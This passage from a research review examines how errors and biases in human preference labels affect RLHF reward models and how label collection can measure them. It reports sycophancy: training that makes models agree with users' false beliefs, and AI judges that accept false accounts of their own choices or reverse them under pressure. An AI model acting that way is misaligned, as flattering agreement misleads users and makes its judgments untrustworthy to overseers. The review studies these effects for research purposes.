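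$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{start}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\eta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\!\left[e^{\eta r}\right]}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the starting model's responses and their rewards. Training makes agreement with the false belief more common exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when e^(ηr) is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, this happens when agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

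Imagine that annotators prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time, which gives it an extra reward of 0.2, and that nothing else affects the reward. If the starting model agrees with the user's false belief 30% of the time, the trained model will agree this often:

| η | Weight of the penalty | Share of agreeing responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 54% |
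| 10 | 0.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 96% |

The annotators' preference is the same in every row. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would slow this growth by cutting the extra reward to 0.12, but weakening the penalty to make up for the smaller rewards would undo that. If the starting model never agreed with the false belief, training would not make it start, because it would be multiplying a probability of zero.

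Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correcting response has a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, and training at η = 0.5 makes them rarer. Training at η = 1 makes them more common, because the few with a reward of 3 become much more likely. Picking the best of many responses carries a similar risk, because the result depends mostly on the highest rewards.

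Shapira and colleagues also trace the leaning back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can favour agreement. For each such pair, let P be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right] > 0$$

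Weak optimisation can therefore reduce agreement even when the agreeing response wins most pairs. If it wins nine pairs by 55 to 45 and loses the tenth by 5 to 95, its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with a user over correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they then picked the best of N responses from another model, agreement rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

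This supports the part of the argument about optimisation better than the part about labels. A reward model that can't identify the right answer might score agreement higher even if its annotators did not favour it. The proofs also assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, as the researchers acknowledge.

### How much random error training tolerates

Other experiments suggest that label errors do much less harm. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and trained four reward models on each. They describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

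Those percentages understate the loss, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that falls from 70% accuracy to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. If it kept only 79%, it would be at 55%. Even so, the order of most pairs stayed the same, and the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% rather than reversing.

More recent figures are similar. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84% with clean labels, 80% with "25%" random noise and 76% with "50%". With "100%" noise, accuracy was near chance. Flipping every label would have pushed it far below chance, so the noise was probably random replacement of labels. Half of the replacements would match the original label by chance, so "50%" noise would then mean that about 25% of labels were flipped. Noise reduced accuracy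 only a little on safety questions, and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of label error on the language model itself. They trained a small model with DPO on simulated preferences and measured its win rate, which was how often a separate reward model, used as the ground truth, scored its responses above the starting model's. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a 45% error rate. The three kinds of error they tried did similar harm at the same rate, but each was centred on the correct preference, so none was a systematic bias.

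Research on checkable answers has found a similar threshold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied automatic checkers that sometimes fail correct programs or pass wrong ones. In their mathematical model, the outcome depends on

$$J = 1 - \text{share of correct answers failed} - \text{share of wrong answers passed}$$

If both kinds of mistake have probability ε, J is 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which random label flips shrink small reward gaps. When J is positive, errors slow learning without changing the final result. When J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. Experiments on Python tasks showed this change at J = 0.

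*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests that the slower learning does more harm. It reports measurable losses when 20% to 30% of annotations are wrong and finds no safe level of error. The two results may be compatible, because real training stops before a run slowed by label errors has time to catch up. A wrong answer key can also cause every correct solution to a problem to be marked wrong, and more attempts by the model don't average out that error.

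### The same error rate with different effects

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Learning Where It Matters*. They used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's comparisons. In some runs they flipped labels at random, and in others they chose which pairs to flip by length, so that the labels favoured shorter responses.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips chosen by length |
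|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

The figures don't fall smoothly, so differences of a point or two mean little. But flipping 10% of labels based on length did more damage than flipping 40% at random.

The reassuring results therefore apply when the chance of an error doesn't depend on what the responses contain, as with misclicks or guesses between equally good answers. They are most reassuring when the developer has plenty of labels and only needs to rank clearly different responses. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues applies when errors favour a feature that the language model can produce more of, such as agreement, length or a confident tone. A dataset with 25% wrong labels could train a good model if careless clicking caused the errors, and a bad one if annotators had consistently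 missed confident falsehoods.

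## Can preference and error be told apart from choices alone?

Preference and error can't be told apart from choices alone, because different combinations of the two can produce exactly the same choices. Collecting more choices doesn't help. A developer has to add an assumption or some other kind of evidence. Some assumptions are easy to accept, for example that annotators usually pick the response they like more. Others are open to dispute and change what the model learns, for example that people who choose longer answers are making a mistake.

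### Strong preferences or careful choices

In the Bradley–Terry formula, β and the reward gap appear only as a product. Suppose response A's reward exceeds response B's by 4 for Ana, whose β is 0.5, and by 1 for Ben, whose β is 2. Ana cares more than Ben about the difference but chooses less carefully, and both pick A 88% of the time.

This doesn't affect the ranking of one person's options, but it can matter when a developer combines labels from several people. If Ben preferred B instead, his labels would cancel out Ana's, and a reward model would score the two responses equally. Yet A would be better by 3 in total, assuming Ana's and Ben's rewards are comparable.

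One solution is to fix the scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives each person a set of weights on different rewards that must add up to 1. If the responses differ in enough ways, only one combination of weights and noise then fits the choices. But this assumes everyone cares the same amount in total, so a person who cares little about everything looks noisy. Another solution is to assume that annotators share the same rewards. If one annotator picks the better response 88% of the time and another picks it 62%, the first annotator's β must be about four times the second's.

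The problem gets worse if the error can differ from pair to pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if each pair can have its own β, any rewards that put every pair in the order most people chose can fit the data perfectly. The choices then determine the order within each pair, but not the size of the gap. If each pair can also have its own bias towards one response, any rewards at all can fit. For example, if A gets 73% of the labels against B, A may be better by 1, or it may be worse by 1 with a bias of 2 in its favour.

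Developers can avoid this by assuming that a bias works the same way everywhere. LMSYS could estimate the effect of length because it gave each model a single score across many answers of different lengths. But such an estimate shows only how much length affects people's choices, not whether they enjoy the extra detail or mistake length for quality.

### Wanting the opposite

The formula also gives the same probabilities if β and all the rewards change sign, because the two minus signs cancel. A person who wants good responses and usually picks them therefore makes the same choices as one who wants bad responses and usually fails to pick them.

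*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves a much more general version of this. It describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

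People usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Here are five explanations of the same annotator's choices:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate, clear responses | Fairly well, with some biases |
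| Inaccurate, unclear responses | Fairly badly, by the same biases in reverse |
| Exactly the responses they pick | Perfectly |
| Exactly the responses they reject | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By fixed rules that ignore rewards |

The last three explanations are among the simplest, because their programs need little more than a description of the behaviour. The second is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs. The first is probably more complex than the last three, because it has to specify the size of every bias, including how much more an arbitrary number shifts valuations of chocolate than of wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour explanations that nobody believes.

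Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. Their results about the other explanations depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since an artificial one could make any explanation short. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't separate the first explanation from its opposite.

They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation can't supply. People often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions already. Standard RLHF makes one too. It treats everything except random error as something people want, which is close to the third explanation.

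Assuming that β is positive rules out an annotator who wants the opposite of everything they choose. The assumption is hard to object to, but it doesn't rule out annotators who are wrong about one feature. Someone who keeps choosing long responses might prefer short ones but wrongly believe that the long ones contain more information.

### Why better prediction doesn't solve it

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out from this table roughly what the person wants. Christiano thinks it remains wide open.

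Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, an AI system needs a model of error that specifies which parts of the person's behaviour to leave out. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

The same problem affects the usual test of a reward model, which is how well it predicts labels it wasn't trained on. If annotators consistently prefer confident falsehoods, a reward model that gives them higher scores will do better on this test than one that doesn't.

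Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving. The argument is more worrying for tasks like designing a city or running a company. Judging a short bug fix is more like driving, while judging advice about a family quarrel is more like running a company.

### The cost of assuming the wrong error

Researchers can't easily measure this effect in real people, because they don't know people's true rewards. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people with known rewards and biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion. An algorithm then estimated the rewards from the simulated people's actions in small decision problems and a driving simulation.

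When the algorithm wrongly assumed ordinary random noise, its estimates were sometimes worse than its initial guess from before it used any of the behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes noisy but far-sighted choices infers that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one.

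The wrong assumption did much more damage than the irrationality itself. In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount still did much better than one that assumed noise. Some biases even made people's preferences easier to infer when the algorithm modelled those biases correctly. In the driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which of four possible reward settings they had. Short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake only if they cared enough about speed, so observing them in effect narrowed the four possibilities to two.

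In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny difference between the error model and their actual behaviour can, in the worst case, produce a very large error in the estimated reward. Their proof relies on a person who is biased at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

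Under two further assumptions, they prove a reassuring limit. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the true reward, θ̂ the estimate and D the average difference between the true choice probabilities and the assumed ones (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence). Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

so improving the error model lowers the limit on the squared error in proportion. One assumption is that a single reward fits the data best once the true error model is known. The other is that the logarithm of each choice's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least c everywhere. As someone cares more about something, they can't become less likely to make a given choice and then more likely again.

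Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated biases and on data from ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the assumed behaviour came closer to a model of how the players really behaved, the estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved.

### Do annotators meet these assumptions?

The theorem and experiments concern demonstrations of a task, but the same assumptions can be checked for comparisons. The best-fitting reward can be unique if the developer fixes the scale and the comparisons connect all the responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that some rewards aren't comparable when the responses aren't all connected. For example, if annotators compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, their choices don't show whether a given poem is better than a given program.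 But assuming a unique best-fitting reward takes the true error model as given, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether a preference for length is an error. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and treat identifying rewards as a separate problem.

The Bradley–Terry formula has the required curvature, but it can be small. If θ is the reward gap and β is 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of picking A. This is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and about 0.01 for a pair that splits 99 to 1. Since c has to hold for every pair, including a 99-to-1 pair makes the limit about 25 times looser.

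Real annotators may violate the curvature assumption. Suppose one response is correct, warm and hesitant, and the other is wrong, cold and confident. Someone who cares little about accuracy picks the correct one for its warmth. Someone who cares more picks the confident one because it sounds accurate, and someone who cares a great deal checks the facts and picks the correct one. The probability of choosing the correct response therefore falls and then rises as concern for accuracy increases, which the assumption rules out.

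Even where both assumptions hold, the limit is useful only if the error model is nearly right. A model that allows only for random noise is a poor fit for annotators who consistently favour longer answers or miss confidently stated falsehoods. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that including roughly the right bias would help, but they specified the type of bias in advance, whereas a developer has to identify it first.

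### Trusting only consistent choices

Economists face a similar problem when they want to know which policy people would prefer but people's choices depend on how the options are presented. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose relying only on choices that don't conflict. On their definition, A is unambiguously chosen over B if the person never picks B when A is available, whatever the circumstances. They prove that these rankings can't form a cycle, so nobody could exploit them to drain a person's money through repeated trades. Where choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel leave the ranking open.

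An annotator who picks response A whether it appears on the left or the right would count as preferring A, and one who always picks the response on the left would count as having no clear preference. However, requiring perfect consistency is too strict for noisy choices, so a developer would need a looser rule, such as requiring the annotator to pick A most of the time in both positions.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about consistent people without observing anyone twice. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Four assumptions make these figures informative:

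- The default doesn't change what customers really prefer.
- The customers who see each default are comparable, as they would be after random assignment.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

It follows that 40% would always give permission, 35% would always refuse and 25% would accept the default. Of the 75% who are consistent, 53% (40/75) prefer to give permission.

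The figures don't show what the other 25% prefer. Goldin and Reck show how much this matters using data from an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1% when employees had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out. By the same calculation, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The estimates of what the rest prefer depend on why they followed the default.

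| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They match consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They differ in how much the decision matters to them | 56% | 69% |

The second row is probably too high, because groups with more consistent employees also tended to have a stronger preference for enrolling.

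Goldin and Reck also suggest changing something that makes people more consistent without changing what they want, such as the time they have to decide. Suppose that with more time, 45% of the customers would always give permission and 50% would always refuse. The extra time has made another 20% of customers consistent, and only a quarter of them prefer to give permission. Annotators may be harder to study this way because, if they construct their preferences while answering, extra time could change the preference as well as the quality of the decision.

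The method has two other weaknesses for preference data. It can classify random answers as consistent. If every annotator flipped a coin, A would get half the labels in either position, and the formula would count everyone as consistent. It also can't detect a bias that is the same under every presentation. If a developer varied only the order of the responses, a bias towards longer ones would count as a genuine preference.

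A developer could instead vary length by showing some annotators a shortened version of a response. But the first of the four assumptions would then require that length is irrelevant to what people want. Almost everyone would accept this for screen position, but many people care about length.

### Evidence from outside the choices

Error is easiest to separate from preference on factual questions. If a developer knows which response is correct and can assume that annotators want the correct one, every wrong choice is an error. The error rate on these questions is a reasonable guide to the rate on similar questions, but not on matters of taste.

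Evidence about what people believed can help with a wider range of choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. They treat this as a mistake because the visitors weren't paying attention to the traffic and would choose differently if they were. A simple test of what the person knew can provide the evidence. A developer could similarly discard a label if the annotator believed a fabricated claim, then correct the claim and ask for a new choice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes earlier attempts to infer people's goals and mistaken beliefs together, which would be useful when nobody can ask them what they believed.

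Response times and repeated items can also give evidence of how strong or stable a preference is, but a stable answer can still be a mistake.

None of this settles which choice to trust when an informed person makes conflicting ones. Someone who knows exactly how an assistant behaves may enjoy its flattery in the evening and wish the next morning that it had been more candid. A developer could ask the person which judgment should count, but Bernheim and Rangel object that the answer is only another choice, made at another time and in another mood, and that asking which answer to trust could go on forever. A developer who trains on the morning's judgment is assuming that reflection deserves more weight than enjoyment, which may well be right but can't be proved from the person's choices.

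## How can preference collection reduce the error or measure it?

Developers can measure random error with fairly little extra labeling by repeating some comparisons, and they can detect some mistakes that annotators share by asking questions whose answers are known. Letting annotators declare a tie keeps some random choices from being recorded as preferences. Response times could in theory show how strong a preference is, but this method has worked mainly in simulations and failed in a test on real comparisons of text. Developers can also train annotators to answer in a particular way or replace them with AI judges, but either change can make labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

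### What response times could add

A label shows which response someone picked but not how strongly they preferred it. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so the time they take may partly indicate its strength. Platforms can record this time without giving annotators extra work.

Psychologists usually explain this pattern with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person comparing responses A and B gathers evidence bit by bit. The total starts at zero and drifts towards A at a rate equal to the reward gap, u, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks A if the total reaches the boundary a, and B if it reaches −a. Someone with a higher boundary waits for more evidence, so they choose more slowly but more consistently.

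In this model, the probability of picking A is 1/(1 + e^(−2au)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2a, so the rationality parameter reflects how much evidence a person waits for.

The time taken adds a second equation. Let c be 1 if the person picks A and −1 if they pick B, and let t be the time they spend deciding. The total always ends at a or −a, so its average at the end is a times the mean choice. Since the noise averages out to zero, the average total must also equal the drift rate times the mean time:

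$$a\,\mathbb{E}[c] = u\,\mathbb{E}[t] \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{u}{a}$$

For any one person, the mean choice divided by the mean time is therefore proportional to the reward gap. Here is an example for someone whose boundary is 2, with time in seconds:

| Reward gap | Picks the better response | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
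| 0.5 | 88% | 0.76 | 3.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 1.93 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

From 50 choices at each gap, a developer could barely tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 2 by the choices alone, because this person would pick the worse response about once in 56 attempts when the gap is 1 and once in 3,000 when it is 2. But the person takes about twice as long to decide when the gap is 1.

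Response times can also help distinguish reward gaps that produce the same choice rate. In the earlier example, Ana (reward gap 4, β 0.5) and Ben (gap 1, β 2) both pick response A 88% of the time. In the drift-diffusion model, their boundaries are 0.25 and 1, and Ben takes 16 times as long on average. A developer who knew their choice rates and mean response times could work out both gaps if the noise in their evidence were equally large.

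However, speed alone would be misleading. A hurried annotator with Ben's reward gap and Ana's boundary would decide about 12 times as fast as Ben and pick the better response only 62% of the time. This annotator's ratio of mean choice to mean time would be four times Ben's, which would wrongly suggest a preference four times as strong.

### Results from simulations

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this ratio to find a person's favourite option within a limited total time. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated how those people would answer further questions. In all three datasets, choices and response times together identified the best option more reliably than choices alone. Response times helped most when preferences were strong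 and added little when preferences were weak.

A developer without response times could concentrate on close pairs, where choices contain more information. But Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that people take longer to judge them, and that nobody knows in advance which pairs are close.

The ratio needs averages, whereas a preference dataset often has only one label per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get around this by training one model to predict the average time for each pair and another to make a rough first estimate of its reward gap. They then fit the final reward gap, r, by minimising the average of

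$$\big(c - (t - \hat t)\,\tilde r - r\,\hat t\big)^2$$

where t̂ is the predicted time and r̃ is the rough estimate. Without the middle term, any mistake in the predicted time would feed straight into the reward. With it, small mistakes in either estimate have very little effect. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the error of the usual method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows far more slowly.

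They tested the method on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, and it estimated rewards more accurately than a method that used choices alone. But they generated both the choices and the response times from the drift-diffusion model. The test shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't show whether people behave that way.

### Response times from real annotators

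*ResponseRank* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that an annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than their slower ones. It ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons, and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps. In simulations, this matched the accuracy of standard training with 61% to 83% of the data.

The test on human data used MultiPref, in which 227 annotators compared AI responses and the platform recorded how long they took. Each method below ranked the comparisons by a different sign of how strong the preference was. The scores are from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test of reward models.

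| Sign of a strong preference | Score |
|---|---|
| None (standard Bradley–Terry training) | 52.6% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |
| Short response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator called the preference clear, not slight | 53.2% |
| Four annotators agreed | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random. One likely reason is that the recorded time included rating several qualities and justifying the choice. Response time also depended heavily on the length of the text, with a correlation of 0.47 for a typical annotator, compared with only −0.08 for how far annotators agreed. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement was even weaker, at −0.05.

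Reading time would be a problem even with a simpler task. Two responses of 300 words take roughly two minutes to read, so a 10% change in reading speed shifts the total by 12 seconds. Decisions about text probably take longer than those in the example above, but variation in reading time could easily hide a difference of a few seconds in deciding. An expert may also read faster than a novice, and someone who answers a message halfway through will seem to have found the choice very hard.

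Agreement among annotators worked better. The reward model reached the standard method's score with about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring agreement took four annotators per pair, so the total number of judgments was nearly three times as large.

Even a perfect measure of preference strength would not reveal systematic error. If response length sways annotators, it adds to the drift, and they may pick a longer but worse response quickly and consistently.

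### Repeating comparisons

Showing an annotator the same pair more than once reveals random error, and swapping the positions of the two responses on the repeat also reveals a habit of favouring one side of the screen. Neither method detects a mistake that the annotator makes every time.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative, and leave open how much checking is enough. Part of the answer is ordinary sampling arithmetic. To estimate a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

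$$n = \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent judgments.

| What the developer wants to estimate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement, if it is about 70% | 80 repeats | 320 repeats |
| Error rate on known answers, if it is about 20% | 60 items | 250 items |
| Share of ties, if it is about 25% | 70 labels | 290 labels |

These are minimums, because several answers from one person are not independent. Three hundred repeats are a small share of a dataset of 50,000 labels, but assessing individual annotators is harder. Twenty repeats from one annotator give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. To have a good chance of distinguishing an annotator with 80% repeat agreement from one with 60%, a developer would need about 80 repeats from each.

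*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found low repeat agreement when people had called one answer only slightly better, so it used only strong preferences to test models. This makes the test less noisy, but it leaves out the close comparisons on which models are most likely to differ.

### Questions with known answers

Developers can mix in pairs where they already know which response is better, perhaps because one contains a false statement or a program that fails. Unlike repeated pairs, these can expose a mistake that every annotator makes. But they can't test judgments of taste, and they depend on the developer's answers being correct.

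What check questions with known answers measure depends on how difficult they are. Ten easy questions are enough to catch most people who click at random. If the pass mark is eight, someone guessing between two options passes about 5% of the time, while someone who gets 95% of such questions right passes 99% of the time. But a careful person who passes may still miss a subtle factual error, because easy questions don't test for that.

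To measure a particular bias, a developer needs comparisons that isolate it. For example, half the annotators might compare a correct answer with a wrong one written in a cautious tone, while the other half see the same pair with the wrong answer written in a confident tone. If confidence raised the error rate from 20% to 30%, the developer would need about 300 judgments of each version to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

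Repeating the known-answer items separates slips from mistaken beliefs. Suppose annotators get 20% of 250 items wrong. If every error is an independent slip, they will get about 10 items wrong both times. If every error comes from a mistaken belief, they will get about 50 wrong both times. More labels from the same people would help with slips, but correcting mistaken beliefs requires better information, such as a source to check or an annotator who knows the subject.

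### Ties and "can't tell"

Many annotators report no preference when the interface lets them. Ties made up 26% of the MultiPref annotations that *ResponseRank* drew on. If annotators had to choose, many of these ties would become random labels.

Developers' treatment of ties affects the rewards. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators prefer response A, five prefer B and 75 see no difference. If the developer discards the ties, A wins 80% of the remaining labels and the fitted reward gap is 1.39. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives A 57.5% and a gap of 0.30. The smaller gap better reflects a group in which most people see no difference. *ResponseRank* discards ties but suggests that they could serve as evidence of a small gap.

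"About the same" and "can't tell" should be separate options, because a single "no preference" button records both answers the same way. A person who likes two poems equally has given evidence that their rewards should be similar, while a person who can't follow either of two proofs has shown only that someone else should judge them.

A tie option doesn't help identify people who are confidently wrong, since they have no reason to use it. Some annotators may also choose it to avoid effort, and others may use it only when two responses are nearly identical. Repeated items and items with known answers can also help detect these problems. For example, someone who marks a tie between a working program and a broken one probably hasn't looked closely or can't tell the difference.

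### Rating or choosing

Developers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect comparisons to be more reliable. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. The students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two responses in each pair or declared no preference. Two students judged each pair.

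| Judgments compared | Same preference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, preferences inferred from ratings | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two people, choosing directly | 59% | 0.40 |
| One person, ratings against choices | 60% | 0.50 |

Choosing produced slightly more agreement between people. The two formats gave different results for the same person 40% of the time. Most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format, while complete reversals made up 12% of all comparisons.

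Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that rating and choosing may measure different things. Older research on preference reversals makes this plausible, but their experiment can't establish it because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same format. A student who chose between the same responses twice might also have changed 30% or 40% of the answers. The pairs on which people disagreed strongly also differed between formats, but with only two judges per pair, chance could produce much of that difference.

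Ratings have the advantage of showing when both responses are bad, and they can help check for position effects. The students chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. They had also rated the first responses slightly higher when they saw each response alone, so Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that quality rather than position explained the difference.

### Training people to fit the model

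Developers could try to make people's answers fit the formula instead of changing the formula to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple video game in which a vehicle earns and loses points on its way to a destination. They taught all participants the scoring rules, then asked them to compare short stretches of play.

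People can reasonably compare stretches of play in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned in each, or they can judge how far the decisions fall short of the best possible play, which researchers call regret. A vehicle that stops to collect a coin may earn more points in a short stretch than one that heads straight for a much larger prize, even though its decisions are worse.

The researchers ran three main experiments. In one, they showed people the points or the regret for each stretch. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these and use it to choose. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

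| What the researchers did | Intended standard | People (control group) | Did labels move towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure | Points | 39 (42) | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Displayed the figure | Regret | 43 (42) | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Taught the method | Points | 10 (10) | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Taught the method | Regret | 10 (10) | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Changed the question | Points | 9 (9) | Slightly, p < 0.05 |
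| Changed the question | Regret | 9 (9) | Slightly, not significant |

The statistical tests compared individual labels, but a few hundred labels from nine or ten people are not independent, so the p-values for the smaller groups are probably too low. Developers also can't display the figures in practice, because if they knew the true rewards, they wouldn't need labels.

Two follow-up experiments had mixed results. In the first, people learned a method in one game and then judged another. Those taught to add up points still did so, but teaching regret had no detectable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. The control group's answers were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for change. In the second, which used a game with random events, a question meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up instead moved answers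 significantly towards regret. A developer who rewords a question should therefore test how the new wording changes people's answers.

Labels that fit a model better usually led to better learned rewards. But people taught to add up points followed the method closely, and the rewards learned from their labels still performed comparatively poorly. The researchers think this is because rewards are hard to identify from points alone.

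Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express a preference, not the underlying reward. That claim is reasonable in a game where the researchers supplied the scoring rules, but it is harder to defend when annotators judge advice or writing, because nobody has given them the true reward. If a developer teaches them to score each response on accuracy and brevity and add up the scores, their labels may become very consistent and easy to predict, but they may record the developer's rule instead of what the annotators would have preferred.

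Training raters is acceptable when the developer wants experts to apply a standard, as with medical accuracy. If the aim is to learn what people want, the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on that training, such as asking untrained users later which response served them better.

The distinction between points and regret mostly disappears when people judge a single response, but it matters more for AI agents that take many steps. An annotator might approve of a coding agent's lucky guess because it fixed the bug, or reject it because the agent should have run the tests first. Developers should word the question to make clear whether they are asking about the result or the agent's decision.

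### Whether AI judges avoid these errors

AI judges don't get tired, and developers can cheaply have them repeat a judgment. Wu tested whether they also stick to their choices, using fifteen models and 200 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. Each model picked a response and explained why. Wu then thanked the model for choosing the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger.

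Nine models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. These rates aren't comparable with the 91% of swaps that human annotators let pass, because the models still had their original answers in context, while people had to rely on memory.

In another version, the models gave their choice without an explanation. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although its choice was still in the conversation. Six models almost always objected in both versions. Some models, but not all, therefore seem to depend on their written reasons to detect a contradiction.

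Most models reversed their choice when Wu described it correctly but told them, without giving a reason, that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The median switching rate was 91.4% among the thirteen models with usable results. A judge that reconsidered each pair on its merits would hardly reverse nine choices out of ten, even though some first choices were doubtless wrong.

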